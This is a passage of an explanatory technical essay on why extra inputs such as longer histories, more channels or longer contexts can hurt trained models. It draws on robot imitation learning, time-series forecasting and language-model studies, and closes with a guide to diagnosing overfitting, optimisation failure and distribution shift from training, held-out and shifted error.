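Chuang and colleagues changed the architecture instead. One part of their network reads the history and learns to predict how much the action will change from one step to the next. A second part combines the features from the first with the current image to choose the action. Repeating the previous action amounts to predicting a change of zero, so this training does little to make the history features encode the previous action.

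The driving study, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, instead finds the steps where a copycat fails and gives them more weight in training. Its argument generalizes the red-light arithmetic. If a copycat is completely wrong whenever the expert's action changes unpredictably and right otherwise, its error equals the share of such steps. Training favors copying when this share is smaller than the error of the policy that would drive best.

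For the policies with history, this raised success from 33.0% to 43.4% when they received the speed, and from 25.7% to 36.8% when they didn't. The 43.4% only matches the success rate of the policy that saw no history. Because the expert in CARLA is a program, Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in the states that each policy reached. Measured against those actions, the policies' average squared error fell from 0.11 to 0.07 with the speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it.

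They also found that, without the speed, the reweighted policy had a lower *unweighted* error on the training data than the policy trained to minimise that error. The copycat explanation alone doesn't predict this. Ordinary training had therefore stopped at a worse fit than the same network could reach. In this case, an optimisation failure contributed to the harm, in addition to the shift between the demonstrations and the rollouts.

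### Newer policies may copy too little

The policies in these experiments mostly used regression, which gives a single best guess for each action. Many newer robots use a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of actions called a *chunk*. When experts perform a task in different ways, a diffusion policy can follow one of those ways instead of averaging them.

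Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how predictable the actions of regression and diffusion policies were on three simulated manipulation tasks. For both the expert and the policy, they predicted each action from only the previous one, then divided the expert's prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. The regression policies scored above 1, as the copycat problem would suggest, but the diffusion policies' actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's. Torne and colleagues conclude that these diffusion policies depend too little on past actions.

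The ratio describes a policy's behaviour, however, not how it uses its inputs. A diffusion policy draws new random numbers for each chunk, so it may switch between ways of doing the task. A policy may also act erratically in unfamiliar states. Either would lower the ratio, even if the network relied on misleading cues in its history. A low ratio is good evidence against simple repetition, but it doesn't show that the history is harmless.

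Repetition remains a problem in some other recent systems. *MOON* (2026) examines four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In a test-time ablation, it restarts each policy from the same position with and without its past images. Clearing these images raised success from 13.7% to 28.6% when a policy had just strayed more than two metres from its route, but lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3% when the policy was on its route.

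After a policy has strayed, it usually needs to turn. In states that followed a forward step, a program given the shortest path continued without turning only 2% of the time. The policies did so 48% of the time with their history and 11% without it.

Old images hurt the policy even when their content was irrelevant. In states at least ten steps after the policy had strayed, keeping the full history lowered success by 13.2 points compared with clearing it. Substituting a history from another building still lowered success by 12.5 points, and substituting images of pure noise lowered it by 7.7. The researchers therefore suspect that the mere presence and length of a history had become a cue for going straight on.

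Clearing the history also made the policies turn more often while they were still on the route, where they went straight less often than the shortest-path program did. Part of the benefit after straying may therefore come from a general tendency to turn when the history is empty, rather than from a better response to the scene. The experiment also doesn't show whether training with history made the policies better or worse overall, because nobody retrained them without it.

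### Histories that the demonstrations don't cover

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter, and that copying is only one symptom of this broader problem. If each moment could look three different ways, there would be 243 possible histories of five moments and 59,049 of ten. Experts rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations include few histories that contain one. A policy that sees more history will therefore meet unfamiliar inputs sooner.

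Literal copying of the last action is unlikely to explain their results. On the real robots, the policy's past images were three to eight seconds apart, too far apart to reveal that action. History still hurt performance in two of the four tasks, even though all four required memory. One task was to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. The policy with history sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration.

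Sobol Mark and colleagues used a simulated keypad to test whether better features would solve the problem. The robot had to enter the code 1112134, and the buttons changed places in every trial. The correct next digit depended on how many digits the robot had already entered. The researchers added an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that taught the image encoder to predict this number directly.

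The extra training improved recognition of the number in new expert demonstrations, but in rollouts recognition fell from 86% to 18%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven possibilities. The share of digits entered correctly fell from about 56% to 19%. The encoder had apparently learned to identify the number from cues that work only when an expert is in control.

Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that coverage is the bottleneck, rather than the architecture or the training objective. The experiment shows that an objective can be right on the demonstrations and still make the policy worse. But a policy that presses the wrong buttons creates stranger histories, which are harder to interpret, so the fall in recognition to 18% may be partly a result of the worse behaviour rather than its cause. The result also comes from a single task.

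Policies that predicted actions in chunks of 50 also did much better than policies that predicted them in chunks of 10. The error in reading the number of digits from the policy's features grew 2.9-fold from expert recordings to rollouts with long chunks, and 7.2-fold with short ones. A policy given the true number as an input did about equally well with either length, so the long chunks mainly helped the policy use its history.

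Policies that predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 before taking a new observation kept much of the advantage, so the benefit must come partly from training and not just from using the history less often. Training on long chunks probably helps because repeating the last action predicts the next few steps well but fails further ahead, which makes copying less useful.

### More demonstrations and different architectures

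If poor coverage causes the harm, more demonstrations should reduce it. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different architectures and history lengths. For each simulated task, they used half the usual number of demonstrations, the usual number, or twice as many.

In the easiest task, lifting a block, longer histories did not lower success at any dataset size. In two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and fitting a square nut onto a peg, longer histories lowered success when there were few demonstrations. The drop shrank as data increased, and with 200 demonstrations of the nut task it was no longer statistically significant.

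Another task required memory, because the robot had to push a block to the centre of a table, move away, and then push the block back to whichever side it had come from. Policies with short histories could only guess the side, but with 24 demonstrations they still did better than policies with long histories. With 48 or more demonstrations, the policies with long histories did better.

With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to learn how to push the block accurately, although policies with short histories learned this from the same demonstrations. When a long-history policy did manage to push the block back to either side, it usually chose the correct one, so the failures had little to do with remembering. The added observations had apparently made the basic skill harder to learn from so few examples.

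The loss also depended on how the history entered the network. The most common design joins the features from all time steps into one long list, which fully connected layers use to adjust the part of the network that generates actions. An alternative, *cross-attention*, keeps the time steps separate and computes how much weight to give each one. The two designs did about equally well with short histories. With long histories and few demonstrations, cross-attention did better, but its advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations increased.

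This resembles the earlier result that fully connected layers need many examples to learn to ignore inputs, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They tested whether model size was responsible, since the common design grows from about 89 million to 235 million weights as the history lengthens. When demonstrations were scarce, giving the two designs the same total number of weights didn't change the result.

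A third design, a diffusion transformer, failed on most tasks in this comparison, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. Torne and colleagues had used a smaller version. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that some earlier reports of severe harm from history stem from a poor choice of architecture and too little data.

On the nut task, with 50 demonstrations and the common design, longer histories lowered both training and validation loss but also lowered success. Agarwal and colleagues take the falling training loss as a sign of overfitting and the falling validation loss as a sign of shift. The validation loss is more informative, because training loss tends to fall with any extra input. If the policies had mainly learned quirks of those 50 demonstrations, their loss on new ones should have risen.

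More demonstrations can help even if the harm from longer histories comes from distribution shift. They include more small errors and corrections, so fewer of the histories in a rollout are unlike those in the training data.

Each success rate comes from one training run, an important weakness that Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. They tested most policies in 200 trials, so their error bars reflect variation between trials but not between training runs. They also saved several versions of each policy and reported the one that succeeded most often in those trials. The broad trends are more trustworthy than any single comparison. The finding about losses is also limited to one task.

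Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for that finding in *WorldToken*. They trained two policies at each history length on simulated kitchen tasks. Held-out error kept falling as the history grew, but success peaked at five time steps and was lower at ten.

Yang and colleagues also took policies trained with ten steps of history and gave them fewer steps at test time. Cutting the history to one step lowered success by up to 22 points, while cutting it to five changed success by at most 2.3 points in either direction. The policies therefore relied heavily on recent observations and very little on the oldest ones.

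Seeing more history doesn't always hurt a policy, even without special measures. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), several ways of training with long histories worked on every task but one. The exception was a version of pushing the T-shaped block, where success fell substantially as the history grew. The researchers suggest causal confusion as the cause but note that the way the simulator draws the scene may be responsible. *Workspace Models* (2026) reports that policies given plain history did worse as tasks required longer memory, and attributes this to shortcuts and the small size of most robot datasets.

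### What the remedies suggest about the cause

Agarwal and colleagues assumed that long histories cause overfitting when data is scarce, and designed *variable-history training* to counter this. The method changes the history length between training steps. One version uses the full length 80% of the time and a random shorter length otherwise. Another starts with short histories and gradually adds longer ones.

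With few demonstrations, the gradual version did as well as the best short-history policy on all three tasks where plain long histories had failed. The network could therefore represent a good policy from the long history, so limited capacity can't explain the original failure. The result is less useful for telling overfitting from optimisation failure, because short histories both discourage reliance on old observations and make early training easier. The most successful version also predicted fewer past actions, which may have helped.

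Varying the history length isn't always enough. In *WorldToken*, a policy with a maximum history of ten steps learns to predict actions from histories of every length between one and ten. Success still fell when the maximum rose from five to ten.

Torne and colleagues test their explanation with *past-action prediction*, which trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken as well as the ones to come. If copying were the main problem, this should lower performance, because it rewards the network for recovering the past actions that a copying policy relies on. Instead, policies trained this way had an average success rate of 70% on four real tasks that required memory. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without this training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

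Others found a smaller benefit. The plain policies of Agarwal and colleagues already predicted past actions and still lost success with long histories when data was scarce. Removing this objective made no consistent difference. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared it with plain history and with their own remedy, keyframes, on the real robots:

| Policy | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Marshmallows | Drawer search |
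|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0% | 6.5% | 40% | 11.1% |
| Plain history | 5% | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| Past-action prediction | 40% | 52% | 35% | 0% |
| Keyframes | 60% | 56% | 65% | 33.3% |

The figures are success rates, except for the stacking puzzle, where they are the average share of the task completed. Predicting past actions helped most with the mugs and the puzzle, where those actions show how far the robot has got. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the key, so past actions don't indicate whether the policy should try that drawer again.

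The same studies got different results from freezing the image encoder, which means training it first and then keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the policy learns from long histories. Torne and colleagues froze it to save time and memory, and found that this didn't reduce success. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to success, especially when combined with past-action prediction, but not on the task of pushing a block away and back. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered the share of correct digits on the keypad from 55.5% to 43.5%.

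Differences in the experiments may explain the conflict. Sobol Mark and colleagues took their encoder from a policy that had seen only current images, and they didn't combine freezing with past-action prediction. The other two groups trained the encoder on short histories first. Freezing stops the encoder from fitting accidental details of past images, but also from learning new features the task needs. On the keypad, the policy has to recognise which button the robot was pressing in an old image, and training on current images alone may not produce the features for that.

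Keyframes address coverage directly. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks about once a second whether a particular event has just happened, such as the robot picking up a mug. The policy receives only the current observation and the images of those events, so two runs that differ in their pauses and failed grasps can look the same to it.

Keyframes gave the best result on all four real tasks, but the samples were small, with only 18 trials for the drawer search. The method also gives the policy information that plain history lacks, because the researchers decide in advance which events matter. The better results therefore don't prove that coverage was the problem.

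Sobol Mark and colleagues, who had collected 900 demonstrations of the mug task, provide more direct evidence by varying the number used for training. At first, adding demonstrations made the policy with plain history worse, perhaps because the new ones contained more varied behaviour. With enough demonstrations, it matched the policy with keyframes, even though it still received all the images that had seemed to cause the problem.

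## Forecasters with more channels and language models with more context

An owner with seven cafés could forecast each café's sales from its own past sales or from the past sales of all seven. Forecasting researchers call each of these series a *channel*. A *channel-independent* model forecasts each channel from its own past alone, while a *channel-dependent* model uses the past of every channel. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) classifies models by this distinction.

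### One series or all of them

Suppose a linear model reads the last 96 values of each series and predicts the next 48. The channel-independent version has 96 × 48 = 4,608 weights and uses the same ones for all seven cafés. The channel-dependent version has 7 × 96 inputs and 7 × 48 outputs, so it has 49 times as many weights. Setting the weights between different cafés to zero and giving every café the same 4,608 weights makes it identical to the channel-independent version, so its lowest possible error can't be higher.

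Yet Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, found that channel-independent models usually predicted better than channel-dependent ones. They trained seven kinds of model both ways on nine datasets, which covered power-grid equipment, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates, weather and influenza. Channel independence lowered the mean squared error by more than 10% in 95 of 120 comparisons and raised it by more than 10% in nine. The average reduction ranged from 26% for linear models to 40% for Informer, a transformer designed for long forecasts.

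The table gives some of the errors for forecasts of 48 steps (24 for influenza). ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly readings from power-grid equipment.

| Dataset | Series | Linear, all series | Linear, own past | Transformer, all series | Transformer, own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 0.402 | 0.345 | 0.861 | 0.655 |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 0.711 | 0.226 | 1.031 | 0.274 |
| Electricity use | 321 | 0.442 | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.185 |
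| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.511 | 0.101 |
| Weather | 21 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.168 |
| Influenza | 7 | 2.343 | 2.847 | 5.309 | 4.307 |

On weather and influenza, the linear model did better with all the series, but the transformer did not.

To explain the results, Han and colleagues solved the linear case exactly by least squares. The channel-dependent model had the lower training error on all nine datasets, but the higher error on later data on all except weather. With many series, its training error could reach zero because there can be more inputs than time steps. In the electricity dataset, 321 customers with 96 past values each give 30,816 inputs, but there are only 26,304 time steps.

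Han and colleagues describe a trade-off between capacity, the lowest error a model family can reach, and robustness, how close a trained model comes to that error on later data. They attribute poor robustness to changes in autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. The best weights for the channel-independent linear model depend only on the average autocorrelation across series, while those for the channel-dependent model depend on the autocorrelation of every series and the correlations between series. The average tends to be more stable than the individual autocorrelations. On ETTh2, its squared change between the training and test periods was about one-twentieth of the change in the least stable series.

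This explains why sharing one set of weights among all the series helps, but not why leaving out the other series helps. If each café had its own weights, they would depend on that café's autocorrelation, however unstable, even if the model received no data from the other cafés. Sharing weights also gives the model seven times as many training examples. The comparison changes both the weight sharing and the inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing inputs.

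The measure of robustness also does not isolate drift. Han and colleagues refitted the weights to the test period and found that the squared change in the predictions was usually more than ten times as large for the channel-dependent model as for the channel-independent one. But weights fitted to two samples differ even without drift. By the regression formulas, the squared change grows roughly with the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. With seven series, the channel-dependent model has seven times the inputs and as little as one-seventh of the examples, so its squared change could be up to 49 times as large without any drift.

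A remedy that Han and colleagues propose gives better evidence of drift. They had the channel-dependent model predict the change from each series' latest value, with an L2 penalty on the weights. Even with a negligible penalty, this cut the linear model's error on ETTh2 from 0.711 to 0.335. Predicting the change hardly limits how much the model can fit noise, but it lets forecasts follow a series whose general level has shifted. It may also make training easier, since the model starts from a sensible forecast.

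With the best of seven penalties, the adjusted models beat the channel-independent ones in 12 of 15 comparisons. This suggests that the other series contain useful information, though the channel-independent models received neither the adjustment nor a choice of penalties.

When Han and colleagues lengthened the input history from 48 steps to 432, the channel-independent models kept improving, but the channel-dependent ones often got worse. With seven series, each extra step adds seven inputs to a channel-dependent forecast and only one to a channel-independent forecast.

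### When the other series help

In some datasets, the series influence one another so strongly that forecasting one without the others discards essential information. *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a channel-dependent model called Chameleon on road traffic and on data from differential equations. A channel-independent version of Chameleon and earlier channel-dependent models had mean squared errors that were on average 61% to 178% higher than Chameleon's. The earlier models also received all the series, so a model needs a suitable design to benefit from the additional series.

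Neither strategy is now best in every case. *HPMixer* (2026) notes that performance depends on the dataset when a model uses only one of them, and that several recent models combine the two. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) still describes the relationships between series as a central problem.

Even an accurate model may not rely on the most useful series. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes between series that are statistically related to the target, series that improve a forecast, and series that a trained model uses. In its experiments, strong neural forecasters did use series other than the one being forecast. But the series that mattered most to each model matched poorly with those measured as most useful, and with those that mattered most to other models. Reliance on chance correlations could explain this, but so could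 redundancy, since two models can get the same information from different series.

### Training language models on longer contexts

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can use. A model with a longer window could learn to ignore distant text, so training with a longer window should not make the model worse. Whether it does is a different question from whether irrelevant text in a prompt misleads a trained model.

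Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, provide the clearest evidence of overfitting to extra context. They trained a small language model on between 200 million and 750 million tokens of web text, using different window lengths, and stopped each run when the validation loss began to rise. Each amount of data had a best window length, beyond which the validation loss was higher, and this length increased with the amount of data.

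Their theory splits the loss at window length l, after training on D tokens, into two parts. Leaving out a constant,

loss = R(l) + A(l) / D^α(l).

R(l) is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees l tokens, and it falls as l grows. The other term is the gap between that loss and the trained model's loss. The exponent α shrinks as l grows, so the gap closes more slowly as data is added. The best window is the length at which a little more context would lower the ideal loss by exactly as much as it widens the gap.

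With more training data, the model could benefit from more context, as we would expect if chance correlations were the problem. The held-out text came from the same source as the training text. A capacity limit can't explain the improvement, because adding data doesn't make a model larger. Optimisation may have contributed, since the model could also train for longer on more data before the validation loss rose.

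It is uncertain how much this matters for the largest models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also concludes that the amount of training data limits how much context a model can use. But its experiments only covered contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, and it does not establish whether the same limit applies to models trained on trillions of tokens.

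In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on long books. Every model processed 10 billion tokens, and for each model size only the context window changed, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on language understanding and factual questions peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens, while the loss on other texts was lowest at about 8,192. The pattern held at all four model sizes and, at the one size where they compared three ways of encoding position, for all three.

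These results are weaker evidence of overfitting because the tests supplied no long context. During training, a model with a 512-token window makes every prediction from fewer than 512 earlier tokens. A model with a 32,768-token window makes less than 2% of its training predictions from so few tokens, so it gets much less practice with short inputs. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found signs that the best window depends partly on the length of the test texts.

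The researchers' explanation is that training stores less information in a model's weights when the text already supplies it. To test this, they fine-tuned existing models on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. None, four or all of the documents were on the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were missing or misleading. The number of training documents never changed, so their relevance must have caused the difference.

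Removing the documents is a test-time ablation, so the lower accuracy is evidence that the models depend on the documents, not that they overfit. Uzunoglu and colleagues also changed this dependence by choosing which weights to train. Training only the attention layers increased it, while training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, made the models more accurate without documents.

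*SkyLadder* (2025) reports that shorter windows gave lower validation perplexity and generally better benchmark scores. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the position encoding, so it can't come from more practice with the encodings of nearby positions. Easier optimisation could still explain it. Earlier work cited by Uzunoglu and colleagues found that starting with short windows and lengthening them is more efficient than using the longest window throughout, much as gradually lengthened histories helped robot policies.

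### Limiting how far attention reaches

Developers can also keep the text long but limit attention. In *sliding-window attention*, each token attends only to the previous w tokens in each layer. Because each layer passes on what earlier layers gathered, l layers can reach back l × w tokens, as *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains. With 24 layers and a window of 128, information can come from about 3,000 tokens back.

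Imposing such a window on a model that trained without one can severely damage its performance. Trained models often give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text because attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention not needed elsewhere still has to be assigned to some token. Performance collapses once the window moves past these first tokens, even though their content is irrelevant. To find out whether long-range attention is useful, researchers need to train a model with the window in place.

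When distant text is useful, a short attention window on its own usually lowers a language model's accuracy. *RATTENTION* (2025) compared a model with full attention to models that used sliding windows in some layers. Smaller windows lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Adding linear attention, which keeps a compressed record of older text, allowed a 512-token window to match or exceed full attention. The distant text was therefore useful, but the model needed only a compressed record of it.

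Many benchmarks are insensitive to how much context a model uses. *MesaNet* (2025) compared attention windows of four tokens and up with full attention over 2,048 tokens. Wider windows helped considerably on tests such as LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. On several common-sense tests, a window of four tokens did almost as well as full attention, so a tie on those tests is weak evidence about whether extra context helps or harms.

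*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found that when models combine sliding windows with a recurrent memory, long windows can make them worse at recalling information from beyond the window. This is probably because a long window makes the memory less necessary during training. The researchers then trained a model by switching randomly between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens, then using only the longer window for the last tenth of training. This model had a lower validation perplexity than any model with a fixed window.

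The model with a fixed 2,048-token window had the same architecture, so it could have represented the better function. Its higher perplexity must be due to overfitting or poor optimisation during training.

Other failures of full attention come from unfamiliar positions. In *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), a windowed model scored 3.01 on texts of 16,384 tokens, while a model with full attention scored 4.84 (lower is better). But the full-attention models did best when the test texts were as long as their training texts. On longer texts, they had to attend over distances absent from their training, while the windowed model still attended only over familiar ones.

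### Irrelevant text in the prompt

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested trained models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts. A program generated problems about the numbers of shops in different places, then added quantities not needed for the solution. The researchers could therefore vary the number of distractors without changing the correct steps, which another program checked.

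On five-step problems, going from one distractor to fifteen reduced the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Both models date from early 2025. The accuracy of their final answers fell less.

Those tests changed only the prompts, but Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with different levels of distraction. The table gives the share of solutions with every step correct, on problems of up to 15 steps.

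| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Light | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 82.3% |

The model trained without distractors did badly when they appeared. Every sentence in its training problems mattered, so it had no reason to learn to leave any out. It couldn't have overfit to distractors, because it saw none in training. Capacity wasn't the limit either, because the same network reached 78% after training on hard distractors.

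A fairer test of overfitting compares each model on the kind of problem it trained on. The model trained without distractors solved 82.0% of its problems, the one trained with light distractors 67.2%, and the one trained with hard distractors 76.3%. Distractors therefore lowered accuracy even when the model had trained with them. Overfitting to irrelevant sentences should get worse as their number grows, but the light distractors lowered accuracy more than the hard ones, which were more numerous. Light distractors may have given the model too little practice at choosing what to use, or the training runs may have varied.

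Prompts can also become harder just by getting longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts of a problem at the start of a prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between them. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems without error, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

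One possible cause is diluted attention. Because attention weights add up to 1, many irrelevant tokens can together take a large share even if each gets little. Suppose each of 100 relevant tokens gets 1,000 times as much weight as an irrelevant one. The relevant tokens receive 99% of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 77% when there are 30,000.

Du and colleagues removed this possibility by masking the irrelevant tokens, which sets their attention weights to zero. The model could then attend only to the tokens that were also in the short prompt, but the question was 30,000 positions further from the facts. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points across two models and four tasks. On grade-school maths, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5%.

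Neither distraction nor dilution can explain these losses. Du and colleagues connect them to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards some positions over others. If this bias is the cause, the harm comes from a shift in position between training and use, rather than from overfitting to the irrelevant text.

Shortening the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral-7B solved 35.5% of the maths problems. When it first copied out the relevant facts and then worked from a new prompt without the essays, it solved 66.7%. Larger commercial models were less sensitive to length. With 30,000 blank tokens in the prompt, GPT-4o lost seven points on the maths problems, and Gemini 2.0 gained six.

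## What training, held-out and shifted error say about the cause

When the restricted model performs better in a retrained ablation, the experimenter knows that the extra input did harm but not how. The two models' training, held-out and shifted errors can narrow down the cause. Training error is the first to compare, because the full model can ignore the input, so the lowest training error it can reach is no higher than the restricted model's.

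### The limit on training error

The full model can match any training loss the restricted model reaches, so if both reach the exact minimum of the same loss, the full model's training loss can't be higher. Suppose the café owner's restricted model finishes training with a loss of 0.30 and the full model with 0.35. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because overfitting lowers training loss. The full model has stopped at least 0.05 above the lowest loss it could reach, which suggests an optimisation failure.

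Before drawing that conclusion, the owner should check that the two runs were comparable. Experimenters sometimes narrow the full model's hidden layers to keep the total number of weights equal. The narrower network may be unable to compute the same function as the restricted model, so its higher loss could reflect unequal capacity. The models may also need different amounts of training. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that robot policies with different history lengths sometimes converged after different numbers of steps. If the owner stops training both models at the same step, the slower one can have the higher loss even though it would have caught up later.

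A weight penalty also complicates the comparison, because training then minimises the error plus the penalty, and the limit applies only to the sum. In the earlier example of temperature and window count, with a ridge penalty of 0.1 and unlimited data, the full model's error was 0.015 above the noise, compared with 0.008 for the restricted model. But the full model's penalty was 0.058, compared with 0.083, so its total was lower and its higher error doesn't mean that training went wrong.

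The limit also does not apply to accuracy when training minimises log loss. Suppose the restricted model gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of 100 training days. It makes no mistakes, but its log loss is 0.67. If the full model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on 95 days and 40% on the other five, it gets five days wrong, but its log loss is only 0.06.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses the training-loss argument to diagnose a problem with very deep image networks. In the original design, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which a shortcut carries around the block unchanged. The paper also tests shortcuts with a learned gate or a small convolution. Either could learn to leave the input unchanged, so the new networks could express everything the original could.

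The original 110-layer network misclassified 6.61% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The error rose to 12.86% with gates and 12.22% with convolutions. Training error rose too, so He and colleagues attributed the harm to optimisation rather than overfitting. The gates in that comparison had started half open. When they started almost fully open, the test error was 6.91%. The network could represent the same functions from either starting point, so the improvement must have come from how training proceeded.

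A lower training loss than the restricted model's does not rule out an optimisation failure in the full model, because the restricted model's loss is only an upper limit on the lowest loss the full model could reach. If the full model could use the dice to reach 0.20 but finished at 0.28, it would beat the restricted model's 0.30 and still be well above the loss it could have reached.

### Four patterns of error

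The table gives invented error rates for full models with different problems. The restricted model is the same throughout.

| Model and likely cause | Training error | Held-out error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Full model: chance correlations | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Full model: a predictor that fails in use | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| Full model: optimisation failure or too little capacity | 14% | 16% | 19% |
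| Full model: the input was needed, or removing it harmed training | 5% | 7% | 10% |

Chance correlations and optimisation failure produce the same held-out and shifted errors here, so an experimenter can't tell them apart from test results alone. Nor can an experimenter tell a needed input from a predictor that will fail in use until conditions change.

The video classifiers of Wang and colleagues fit the chance-correlation pattern. On Kinetics and a dataset of sports videos, the network with sound and pictures had lower training error but higher validation error than the network with pictures alone. The pattern of a predictor that fails in use fits the robot policies whose training and held-out losses fell with longer histories, but whose success fell too.

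Lower training error with higher held-out error shows that the full model has fitted something that doesn't carry over to new cases, but not that it fitted chance correlations in the extra input itself. The networks of Shah and colleagues would have produced the same pattern. They relied on a simple input that really did predict the label, then apparently memorised the examples whose labels it didn't determine.

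When the restricted model does worse on training, held-out and shifted data, either it needed the missing input or removing the input made training harder. Both raise its training error, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. On Floyd–Warshall, for example, a network still did better than the restricted one after its gate had nearly blocked past states, which suggests that removing those states had harmed training.

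For some models, a formula extracts more from the same measurements. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, report a result by Amari and Murata for models with d weights that training fits to n examples by minimising log loss. If L is the lowest expected loss the model family can reach, then for large n

training loss ≈ L − d/(2n)

held-out loss ≈ L + d/(2n).

If the family doesn't contain the true function, L is the loss of the closest function in the family, and d becomes an effective number of weights.

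The midpoint of the two losses is therefore an estimate of L. Suppose L is 0.500 and the owner has 1,000 days of records. A restricted model with six weights should have a training loss of about 0.497 and a held-out loss of about 0.503. With fifty more weights, the full model's losses should be about 0.472 and 0.528. Both midpoints are 0.500, so the extra inputs add nothing to the best prediction the family can make. A lower midpoint for the full model would mean that the extra inputs carry useful information and might improve predictions with more data. A higher midpoint would suggest that training had stopped too early.

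This estimate is reliable only when there are far more examples than weights. In the regression with 55 inputs and 100 examples, the midpoint is 1.35 when it should be 1. The formula is also not useful for a large network that fits every training example.

### What more data changes

The formula also predicts how the harm from chance correlations shrinks as training data grows. If the extra inputs are irrelevant and add k weights, the full model's held-out loss exceeds the restricted model's by about k/(2n), where n is the number of days of training data. With fifty extra weights, the gap is about 0.025 after 1,000 days, 0.0125 after 2,000 and 0.00625 after 4,000. The owner can multiply each gap by the number of days and check whether the product stays roughly constant.

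If the extra inputs also lower the best reachable loss by v, the gap becomes

k/(2n) − v.

The full model overtakes the restricted one when n exceeds k/(2v). With fifty extra weights and a v of 0.01, that takes 2,500 days.

Similar reasoning applies to a neural network of fixed size. The training loss is an average over n examples, so random variation in the sample moves the trained weights away from their best values by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/n. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule under smoothness assumptions and confirms it for deep networks on standard datasets, provided the network is small relative to the data.

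Networks large enough to fit every example improve more slowly. Bahri and colleagues treat such a network as filling in the gaps between training examples. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so the gaps narrow slowly when d is large. The theory suggests that a typical network's loss shrinks roughly as n^(−4/d), where n is the number of training examples. Networks trained to imitate other networks followed this rule, though the relation was less clear on real images.

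Suppose the needed inputs vary in ten dimensions, and ten irrelevant inputs raise the total to twenty. If the network does nothing to ignore them, the exponent falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the losses are exactly n^(−0.4) and n^(−0.2), the gap between them is 0.24 with 100 examples and still 0.13 with 10,000. Under the 1/n rule, the same increase in data would remove 99% of the gap.

The 1/n rule also fails when models grow along with their training data, as language models usually do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites exponents of only about 1/20 to 1/10 for this case. At 1/10, ten times as much data lowers the reducible part of the loss by 21%. So a gap that closes slowly can still come from too few examples.

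The car park example differs from the dice example because, even with unlimited records of the same kind, the full model's log loss in use is 0.66 higher than that of the forecast alone.

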